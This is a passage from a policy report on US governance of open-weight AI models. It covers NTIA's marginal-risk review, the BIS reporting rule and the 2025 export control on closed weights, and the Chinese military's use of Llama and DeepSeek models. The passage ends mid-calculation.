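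NTIA accepted compute as a rough first way to identify models that deserve a closer look. It warned that better algorithms and hardware would make any fixed compute threshold outdated, and it wanted the government to consider other factors, such as the training data and how a model performs in tests.

### The consultation on open weights

Biden dealt with open weights separately, in section 4.6, which placed no duty on developers. He wrote that publishing a model's weights can greatly benefit innovation but can also endanger security, for example because people can remove the model's safeguards. He gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and send him a report with recommendations. The department had to ask about the risks of fine-tuning these models or removing their safeguards, the benefits for research (including safety research), and voluntary, regulatory and international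 ways to manage both.

NTIA opened the consultation with a request for comment on 26 February 2024 (NTIA, 2024). It received 332 comments and held two public events. Most commenters who discussed how to assess risk agreed that NTIA should consider marginal risk, meaning only the risk that open release adds.

### How to assess marginal risk

The day after NTIA opened its consultation, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess marginal risk. The 25 authors included academics and staff of organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. NTIA used their definition of marginal risk in its report. Their method has six steps:

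1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how they would do it and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to the use of AI to find software flaws automatically. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws this way. Closed models might not stop them either, since a provider would struggle to tell an attacker's request from a security engineer's. They concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that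 defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The conclusion therefore applies to the models of early 2024 and may not apply to the far more capable models of 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to sexual images of real people made without their consent and reached a very different conclusion, judging the marginal risk considerable and the available defences weak. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, but open image models let them make convincing pictures of a particular person with little skill. Users could easily get around the safeguards, and some of the models ran on a phone.

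They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had not completed all the steps. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the danger to society, though the studies were not necessarily wrong. For example, a study might show that an open model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus without checking whether the same information is easy to find online.

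An open model may look dangerous next to an ideal closed model whose safeguards always work, but less so next to a real one that users can trick or fine-tune. Kapoor and colleagues were right to insist on comparing open models with real closed ones. They also acknowledged that their method can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. It also offers no way to weigh a model's risks against its benefits or the downsides of keeping it closed, as they noted, so the method alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model.

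### What NTIA found

In its July 2024 report, NTIA reviewed the possible harms and benefits of open model weights. It counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it differed between open and closed models, exceeded what other technologies and smaller models already produced, and would come from future open models beyond those already released.

NTIA reported that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons of mass destruction than information already on the internet. A weapon-maker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skills, which may be harder to obtain than a design. NTIA was more worried about future models with better reasoning or specialised data, and about biological design tools, which could create new information instead of repeating published information.

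The review found the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. According to the review, open models might help attackers most in the near term with phishing and other ways of deceiving people. But a company could also use an open model to defend its systems without sending sensitive data to an outside provider. Open weights also let academics and independent auditors look for flaws and study how models work, which the developers of closed models often prevent.

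NTIA thought that rival states could use American open models for military and intelligence work, and that these models could save them the money and advanced chips needed to train their own, which would weaken US export controls on chips. But NTIA did not know how much American models added to what these states could do themselves. OpenAI had told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign governments who were using ChatGPT. OpenAI could do this partly because ChatGPT is closed, but NTIA noted that the case also showed that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones were available.

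The geopolitical benefits came from foreign adoption. If people abroad built products on American open models, the United States would have more influence over technical standards, and those people might rely less on models from rival countries. When NTIA wrote, many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, so rival states would gain less from American weights, and withdrawing those weights would do more harm to the United States.

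The clearest evidence of harm concerned sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. NTIA concluded that open models had increased the marginal risk, because people could make such images fast enough to overwhelm online platforms and the police. Yet the models used to make them were too small to meet the definition in Biden's order. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the main examples, had 860 million parameters, so a ban on publishing dual-use foundation models would not have covered it.

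NTIA was less sure about political disinformation. Open models made it cheaper to produce, but some researchers thought the main difficulty was getting people to see it. The possible economic benefits were also uncertain. Open models could help small companies build products and give customers more choice, but they would probably do little to reduce the dominance of the few companies that could afford to train the most advanced models.

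### Why NTIA advised monitoring

NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the publication of weights, monitor the risks and prepare to act, or not intervene and perhaps promote openness.

NTIA considered restrictions including bans on publication, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and staged releases that widen access over time. These might keep dangerous models from criminals and rival states. They would also hinder research, could push investment and talent abroad, and would achieve little if other countries continued to publish comparable models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protected the publication of weights, as some courts had held for software. NTIA did not examine the government's legal powers closely. It suggested that existing laws might be enough and gave the Export Administration Act as an example, although the 2018 Act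 had largely replaced it. BIS would also have had to change the published exclusion before it could control exports of published weights.

Monitoring would preserve the benefits of open models and give the government time to build expertise, but it would cost money and burden companies with requests for sensitive information. A hands-off policy would burden developers least, but it would leave the government poorly informed and slow to respond if a model turned out to be dangerous.

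NTIA recommended monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It also argued that a ban would cut off the research needed to determine whether restrictions were justified. The fact sheet from NTIA (2024) was more favourable to open models than this conclusion, and presented the recommendations as support for making powerful models widely available.

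Under NTIA's plan, the government would choose warning signs for each risk, decide in advance what level would justify action, and then test models against it. NTIA gave an example for weapons, based on how much training a person would need to build one with a model's help and how easy the materials would be to get. In the example, the government would limit open weights and access to closed models if an average person could build the weapon with materials from a heavily regulated supplier. It would take no action if building the weapon with the same materials required a specialised doctorate. In other cases, officials could restrict the materials instead.

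### When evidence comes too late

NTIA acknowledged a serious problem with waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly test models that developers have already released, so the evidence that would justify restricting an open model might appear only after release, when it is too late to act.

Uncertainty is therefore a weaker reason to favour publication than it might seem. If the government delays a harmless model, people lose the use of it for some months, but allowing a dangerous one to be published is a permanent mistake. This gives the government a reason to demand evidence of safety before publication instead of waiting for evidence of danger, at least when the possible harm is very large.

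NTIA proposed monitoring closed models, which usually gain new abilities first, so that officials could test them and decide what to do before an open model caught up. It called this interval the "policymaking runway". The plan depends on closed developers cooperating and on the interval being long enough. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for cyber capabilities in 2026. That is shorter than the 270 days, about nine months, that Biden allowed for NTIA's report alone. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

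The focus on marginal risk could also lead officials to approve every release in a series of open models because each adds only a little danger, even though the total increase is large. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another. Its proposed thresholds would help because they measure what people can do with a model's help, not only how much the newest release adds.

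Publication can't be undone, but that doesn't justify a general ban. Almost any model could have an undiscovered danger, and a ban would prevent outsiders from studying the models while doing nothing about foreign releases. Testing the most capable models before release would address the problem better. NTIA recommended that the government decide which models needed testing, and OpenAI later tested gpt-oss for biological and cyber misuse before releasing it.

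### The proposed reporting rule

The Commerce Department started collecting information before NTIA finished its report. On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. It then proposed a permanent system, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September.

BIS proposed requiring American companies and individuals, and anyone else in the United States, to notify it every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions, which they would have to answer within 30 days. It would cover biological models in a separate survey. It kept the threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second but raised the minimum speed of their internal connections from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

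Although BIS also runs the export controls, it based this proposal on the Defense Production Act, so the proposal didn't depend on whether the exclusion for published material covered a model's weights. The Act did require BIS to connect the reports to national defence. BIS argued that makers of military equipment would increasingly depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether they would be available, reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare the defence industry for enemies who used such models to develop weapons.

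The proposal would not have required companies to get approval to train or publish a model. A company planning a large open-weight model would have had to disclose the training run, but BIS did not specifically propose asking whether the company intended to publish the weights. Its list of topics was open-ended, so BIS could have added that question.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It acknowledged that the threshold of 10^26 operations was more than developers had used for "all or virtually all models in use". Training Llama 3.1 405B would not have triggered a report, and neither would fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards, even though BIS counted fine-tuning as training. Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters on a billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^21 operations,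 roughly one forty-thousandth of the threshold.

The proposal was therefore most useful as an early warning about the next generation of very large models. The government could not have learned much from it about existing open models or their misuse. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, questioned the use of computing thresholds.

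### Revocation and what survived

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Later that month he signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January. It required officials to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Biden's order. The rescission removed the presidential instruction behind the proposed reporting rule. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later administration could still use it to demand similar information from developers.

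NTIA's report was only advisory. Its recommendation against restricting open weights still matches American law, but NTIA had expected the government to collect much of its evidence under the executive order, which has since been revoked.

Some ideas from Biden's order reappeared in other rules. BIS used the 10^26 threshold in its January 2025 export rule on closed weights, and China's draft licensing of large models also uses a compute threshold. In 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which assigns some tasks similar to those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Trump's order expands voluntary government oversight of advanced models without requiring developers to get a licence or clearance before release.

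## Llama and Chinese military research

When NTIA published its review in July 2024, it did not know how much American open models added to what rival armed forces could do themselves. On 1 November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had turned an early version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) quoted an analyst who called this the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were systematically trying to use open models for military purposes. There is little doubt that the researchers used American weights, but it is much harder to show that they gained anything important from them.

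### ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online. Two of its six authors worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and the other four at two universities. The team wanted a model for open-source intelligence, or intelligence drawn from public material such as news sites, because existing models invented facts too often for this work.

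ChatBIT's developers compared it with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American university researchers had made from the same Llama model. On questions about military knowledge, ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on a measure called BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of another, ROUGE. Both measures score an answer, usually from 0 to 100, by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference answer, whether or not it is true. ChatBIT had been trained on military dialogues, so it could have gained a few points simply by picking up their phrasing.

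ChatBIT may also have learned some facts. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) recounts an example from the ChatBIT paper in which ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna got it wrong. But an analyst could have found the same information on the laboratory's website.

Nobody had measured ChatBIT against GPT-4 when Pomfret and Pang reported that it had outperformed models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. Cheung's account shows that the 90% figure describes Vicuna. The figure is too generous even for Vicuna, because its developers had claimed about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and had used GPT-4 only as the judge.

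Sources also disagree about the base model. Pomfret and Pang called it Llama 2 13B but dated its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Zhang and colleagues identified the base model as the first Llama. Meta had given those weights only to researchers who applied for them, but somebody posted them on a public forum about a week later. The best-known case of PLA use may therefore have started from a leaked copy. A rule against publishing weights would not have prevented the leak, although better security might have.

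Zhang and colleagues wrote that, after technical refinement, they would explore using ChatBIT for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They did not say whether anyone had put it into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That comparison is a little unfair, since fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training, and Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned it on only about 70,000 conversations. Still, Pineau had good reason to doubt that ChatBIT could do much that Llama could not.

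Other Chinese defence researchers worked with Llama, all in research or design. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat. Cheung reports that this raised the simulation's reward scores by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at Norinco, a state arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in war games. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, reports that a patent application from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, for a system that processes satellite images, referred repeatedly to two small Meta models.

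### Meta's ban on military use

Meta's terms prohibited the use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and for developing weapons. When Reuters asked about ChatBIT, Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, said that any PLA use was unauthorised and broke the company's acceptable use policy.

Meta could do little more than object, since it had no control over downloaded copies. It could in theory have sued for breach of the licence, but a Chinese military institute would have had little reason to fear an American judgment, and a judgment would not have erased its copies. Cheung calls such licence terms "paper tigers". RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also describes enforcement as a challenge because users can modify a released model for new purposes.

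American export law didn't fill the gap, because it let Meta publish Llama 2 for everyone without a licence.

Meta's ban on military use applied to the American armed forces too. On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters article, Meta announced an exception to its policy, making Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Until then, the ban had in practice constrained American agencies and their suppliers more than the PLA, because they were more concerned with complying with the licence. The exception removed that disadvantage but did nothing to limit Chinese use.

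### The move to Chinese models

Since early 2025, most of the evidence of PLA interest in open models has concerned Chinese ones, above all DeepSeek's. Much of it comes from procurement notices, in which military units invite companies to bid for work. Haver found over 150 references to DeepSeek in the procurement documents of the PLA and China's defence industry by late May 2025, though some documents accounted for several references. The earliest dated from February, the month after DeepSeek released its R1 model. In October, Reuters reported seeing a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) points out that these are small numbers for a procurement platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

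In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 notice in which a unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other notices were for DeepSeek models to help command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack". In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber range, a training environment for computer warfare, with functions including "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

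Two committees of the US House of Representatives cited further notices in a November 2026 report on Chinese open models. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), one from October 2024 called for GLM, a model family from the Beijing company Zhipu, to run on a military office network. In January 2026, the military sought servers for a command system that would support both Qwen and DeepSeek. A request in May required DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to run entirely on an internal network with no internet connection. Open weights make this kind of offline use easy, while an ordinary online service cannot offer it.

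The House committees also cited a 10 July notice for a cyber range. It uses the same phrases about attack and penetration that McFaul and Bresnick had found in the Anhui notice of March 2025. The two notices may concern the same project, so counting them separately could exaggerate the activity.

A procurement notice is evidence that a unit wanted something, but the purchase may have fallen through or the product may never have worked. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 as a guide to the PLA's priorities and ambitions. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that such documents can't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek.

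There is less evidence of actual use. Cheung and Lau found that companies, most of them private, had won contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA, and that some pilot projects had begun. TRS, a Chinese contractor, has reportedly supplied the PLA with an intelligence model built on DeepSeek, although Haver warns that sellers of these tools have reason to exaggerate. In February 2025, Norinco unveiled a vehicle, said to run on DeepSeek, that could carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. Reuters could not confirm whether companies had built all the products it examined.

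The clearest first-hand statement came from a senior engineer who had worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighter jets and who said publicly that a team at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute was using DeepSeek. The institute, however, belongs to a state-owned company rather than to the PLA. Parts of the PLA probably now use DeepSeek for intelligence and office work, but the public evidence does not establish that any unit has used it in combat.

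Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles, and reported that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

Chinese military research still involves American weights. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which require a US licence for sale to China, to support research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek had made its 70-billion-parameter version of R1 by fine-tuning a Llama model on R1's answers, so the laboratory was probably planning to use a model built on Meta's weights.

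### Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force

In an annex to the November 2026 House report, the committees identified several visits to the headquarters of the model developer Zhipu by people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force, most recently in August. They understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The report also has a classified annex, which may contain stronger evidence.

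Zhipu would be a natural choice for a cyber unit because, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US standards agency NIST had identified the company's newest model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. But the Cyberspace Force can download that model without visiting Zhipu. If the visits had a military purpose, the bureau more likely wanted something that Zhipu does not publish, such as engineering help, a custom version or early access to the next model. The annex is therefore better evidence of a possible relationship between Zhipu and the PLA than of any danger in publishing weights.

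Zhipu is already on the Entity List, but the listing doesn't prevent it from publishing its own weights or downloading American ones.

### What the PLA would have lost without American weights

Suppose Meta had kept the first Llama secure and the ChatBIT researchers had needed to train an equivalent. Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter version on about a trillion tokens, so the formula for training compute gives:

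6 × (13 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) ≈ 7.8 × 10^22 operations

One Nvidia A100, a standard training chip of the time, would need about 140,000 hours for this training at half its peak speed. A thousand of them would need about six days. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the computing would cost about $280,000, not counting staff, data or failed attempts. The United States banned exports of the A100 to China in 2022, but Reuters found mentions of it in 35 patent applications from the National University of Defense Technology and a group of Chinese universities with a history of defence research. An army as large as the PLA could have afforded the computing and could probably have obtained the chips.

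Using another open model would have been easier. In December 2024, Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, applied with others for a patent on a system that turns English-language websites into Chinese news briefs. The application mentioned Llama, BLOOM (from an international research project) and three Chinese models: ChatGLM, Qwen and one from Baichuan. A Chinese defence contractor, DataExa, appears to have used ChatGLM for an intelligence chatbot as early as November 2023. A Chinese model might even have suited ChatBIT better, since Cheung notes that Llama's training data included little Chinese. Without Llama, the researchers could probably still have done the project, with some loss of convenience and perhaps of quality.

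Even if weights had been restricted, Chinese military researchers would still have had access to closed models. In June 2024, another institute of the Academy of Military Science applied for a patent that discussed fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI could at least cut off such a user if it noticed.

The case for restriction was stronger for Meta's largest models. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, took nearly 500 times as much computing to train as the first 13-billion-parameter Llama. At the same assumed price, training it would cost over $130 million, and far fewer organisations could have done it. A ban on publication would have denied the PLA that saving only briefly, because in December 2024 DeepSeek published V3, a model it had trained from scratch that matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on many tests.

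The PLA would lose even less now if American developers stopped publishing model weights. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon told Congress in December 2025 that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap with the leading American models during 2024. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, judged that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with their foreign counterparts or even pulled ahead. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. A PLA unit that wants the best open weights will usually choose Chinese ones, and Beijing encourages this because it wants to depend less on Western technology. The PLA might miss out on an occasional specialised American model, but it would keep every copy it had already downloaded.

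McFaul and Bresnick argue for restricting chips instead. Chinese companies train the models that the PLA adopts, often on American-designed hardware, so slowing those companies should also slow the PLA. That argument doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes weights. The American models that the PLA would find hardest to replace are closed, and it could get their weights only if a developer handed them over or somebody stole them.

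## The January 2025 rule that controlled closed weights and exempted open ones

In January 2025, BIS restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models to keep rival states from buying or stealing them. It deliberately exempted published weights. Eight months earlier, some members of Congress had proposed broader powers.

### The ENFORCE Act

On 8 May 2024 two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), or ENFORCE Act, in the US Congress. It would have let the President require US persons, anywhere in the world, to get a Commerce Department licence before exporting a "covered artificial intelligence system", including its weights. The President could also have required a licence for other activities that might support the design, development, maintenance or use of such a system.

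The bill would have given Commerce a year to write a permanent definition of a covered system. Until then, the term would have meant a system that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security. The bill's three examples closely followed those in Biden's 2023 order, and both documents covered systems even if they had safeguards. Unlike the order, the bill set no minimum size, and it also covered systems that merely resembled models in which dangerous abilities had emerged unexpectedly.

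The bill's sponsors were worried mainly about China. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi warned that AI could enable a future cyberattack on the United States, and that officials had no power to stop the Chinese Communist Party and its military from acquiring systems that would help. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the government could keep critical hardware from adversaries' armed forces but lacked equally clear tools for AI software. Both statements appear in the committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control*.

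The bill did not mention open-source software, but its wording gave open-source developers strong grounds to object. Published weights normally do not need an export license because they are not subject to the EAR. The bill would have let the President license exports of covered systems "including items that are not subject to control under this subchapter", which could have included published weights. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, generally stops the President from blocking exports of information such as books and films, except for items controlled under an older export law. The bill would also have replaced the reference to that older law with one to the 2018 Act, so an AI system controlled under the 2018 Act could have lost this protection.

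The definition also burdened open models more than closed ones. It covered a system that "could foreseeably be modified" to become dangerous, and a developer who publishes weights can hardly rule out such modification. An American might have needed a licence just to review code for a covered open model, because the review supported the model's development.

These powers were optional. The committee promised in its announcement that the bill would give BIS no authority over existing systems, but the bill as introduced contained no such limit. Perhaps the sponsors thought that no existing system was dangerous enough to qualify, but developers would have had to rely on officials to agree.

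The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, the last action the legislative tracker Open States lists. McCaul said at the time that BIS "lacks the clear legal authority" to control exports of AI systems, according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. The full House never voted on the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

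Ten days later BIS used the 2018 Act, unamended, to control the weights of advanced closed models. The gap in the law was therefore narrower than McCaul had suggested. BIS did not need the ENFORCE Act to control unpublished weights, although that bill would have given it clearer legal authority to control published ones.

### What 4E091 covered

The new control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Most of the rule concerned advanced AI chips. It required a licence to export them anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies, and limited how many most other countries could buy. For model weights, BIS created a new entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, which covered the parameters of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023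 order.

BIS used training compute as a rough measure of a model's ability and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations partly because it thought controlling smaller models would achieve nothing, since companies already stored their weights around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. Government experts expected the next generation of models, above 10^26, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

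An exporter had to count the operations in every stage of training, including fine-tuning, with the same formula used for the Llama 3.1 estimate. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, as in distillation, the exporter also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the exporter had to count the operations used to train it as well.

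Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and uses a fifth of them to train on private answers from a closed model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The total is at least 1.2 × 10^26, so 4E091 covers the new model. If the older model's weights had been public, its training would not have counted, and the new model would probably have stayed below the threshold.

The control also applied to weights that foreign companies trained outside the United States using advanced chips or computers subject to the EAR. BIS found that many foreign developers of advanced models relied on such hardware. A company that trained a closed model in Paris on Nvidia chips could therefore need an American licence to export the weights from France.

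BIS didn't restrict the use of a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. The 2025 rule also exempted deemed exports to permanent employees of companies from the United States and 18 favoured places, so an American laboratory could show its weights to a foreign engineer on its permanent staff without a licence. Commerce took a broader view of hosted models in its June 2026 directive to Anthropic.

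### Where controlled weights could go

The rule favoured 18 places: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union (Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). A company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in any of these places or the United States could receive controlled weights under a licence exception. It could store them anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, as long as the storage met BIS's security conditions.

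BIS would review applications from companies based anywhere else with a presumption of denial. Where a company had its headquarters therefore mattered more than where it kept its servers. An American cloud provider could store a controlled model in a suitable data centre in India, but an Indian bank would probably not get permission to keep the same weights there.

The list left out the other 17 EU members, so a German company could use the exception and a Polish one could not. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* criticised the rule for splitting the EU's internal market.

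To meet the storage conditions, a data centre had to satisfy the US government's high-security standard for cloud services, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Its server areas could not have windows, and it needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response. The operator had to vet anyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the governments, armed forces or intelligence services of Macau or the embargoed countries.

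The operator also had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, it could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10^12 bytes. Six months is about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds, so the limit works out as:

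(2 × 10^12) ÷ (1.58 × 10^7) ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

That is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to meet these conditions, eight months longer than it gave them for most of the rule.

### The two exemptions

4E091 did not apply to a model whose weights were "published", as § 734.7 of the EAR already defined that term. The security conditions also included a statement that nothing in them prevented the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

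People could also do a good deal of further training on a published model before the result fell under 4E091, even if they kept the new weights private. The control set the limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a figure based on the best open model, whichever was higher. (BIS's explanation of the rule gave the first number as 2 × 10^25.) Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens would use about a ten-thousandth of the 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

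BIS also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal or divert such a model when a stronger one was free to download. The scope of the control therefore depended partly on foreign availability. In 1996, by contrast, Clinton kept encryption products under control even when comparable ones were available abroad.

A closed model qualified for this exemption if it was trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to train a model as capable, on a set of widely used benchmarks, as the best open one. Exporters had to estimate that number of operations. They could rely on guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or they could ask BIS to classify a model.

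### How an open release could free a closed model

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to install its weights at a bank in Brazil. At that time, training a model as good as the best open one took 5 × 10^25 operations with the best published methods. The company used more operations than both that figure and 10^26, so 4E091 covers its model. Brazil isn't one of the favoured places, and BIS would probably refuse a licence.

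A developer in another country then publishes a much stronger model. Matching it with the best published methods would take 3 × 10^26 operations. The company's model took fewer operations than that to train, so 4E091 no longer covers it, and the company can now send the weights to the Brazilian bank without a licence. Restrictions such as the Entity List still apply because the company's weights are unpublished.

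Another closed model, trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, would still be subject to export controls. The allowance for further training of published models would triple, from 2.5 × 10^25 operations to 7.5 × 10^25. The 3 × 10^26 figure would not fall if somebody later published a way to train models with less computation, because BIS specified that better algorithms should not reduce it.

The American company's model could even be better than the open one. BIS observed that closed developers had private methods that got more ability out of the same compute. A company with such methods might use 2 × 10^26 operations to build a model that published methods could match only with 5 × 10^26. The new open release would lift controls on that model too, because the test was based on the compute used to train a model, not on its abilities. The exemption could therefore lift controls on the kind of model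 that foreign armies would most want to steal.

### Why BIS exempted open weights

BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so controlling open weights would have had no immediate effect. It also judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and concluded that "for now" the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks.

Like NTIA, BIS expected outside researchers to use open weights to study risks and develop defences. It also noted that small companies had used open-weight models to build many of the leading translation applications. Only the developer, its business partners and thieves could use a closed model's weights, so the public would lose much less from restrictions on moving those weights.

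This was a reasonable judgment about the models of January 2025, and BIS didn't present it as permanent. The agency cited NTIA's 2024 plan for monitoring open models and wrote that the government would consider what to do if the risks grew. But it set no level of danger at which the exemption would end. A developer could publish a far more capable model before officials had time to respond.

### Controlled weights, uncontrolled publication

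BIS justified the strict control on closed weights on the grounds that even a single leak would be serious. A terrorist organisation that obtained an advanced model's weights could keep all the model's abilities permanently and copy the file for others. The same would be true if the developer published the weights. Under the rule, BIS might have refused an American company permission to give a model to one bank in Brazil, yet the company could have published the same weights for everyone, including the Chinese military.

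The LessWrong essay *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that such provisions made the weight control "largely symbolic", but this is an overstatement for companies that keep their weights closed. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model usually wants to sell access to it, so it has a reason not to publish the weights. The rule would have restricted such a company's private transfers and set security standards for weights stored abroad. Those controls would still have served a purpose after another developer published a model, unless that model was as good. The criticism is much stronger for developers that want to publish, because the rule would not have stopped them, however dangerous their models.

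*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that companies in the many countries that were neither favoured nor embargoed could use open release as an "escape hatch". If they trained a model on American-controlled hardware, its weights fell under US export law unless they published them. CSIS thought this would encourage those countries to turn to open models and let China present itself as the patron of open development.

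This way around the controls would have mattered less for companies training their own frontier models, because the same rule made such training difficult. BIS set the chip limits for approved data centres in those countries about a year behind what it expected the most advanced models to require, and barred operators from training models covered by 4E091 there without permission. It would have mattered more for companies choosing a model to use, since a bank that could not keep the weights of the best American closed models on its own servers could still download a Chinese open model and run it there.

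### DeepSeek R1 and the Hawley bill

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, a week after BIS issued the rule. R1 rivalled OpenAI's closed o1 model on several tests of mathematics and coding, which weakened BIS's assumption that open models were safely behind. It also exposed a weakness in the compute threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

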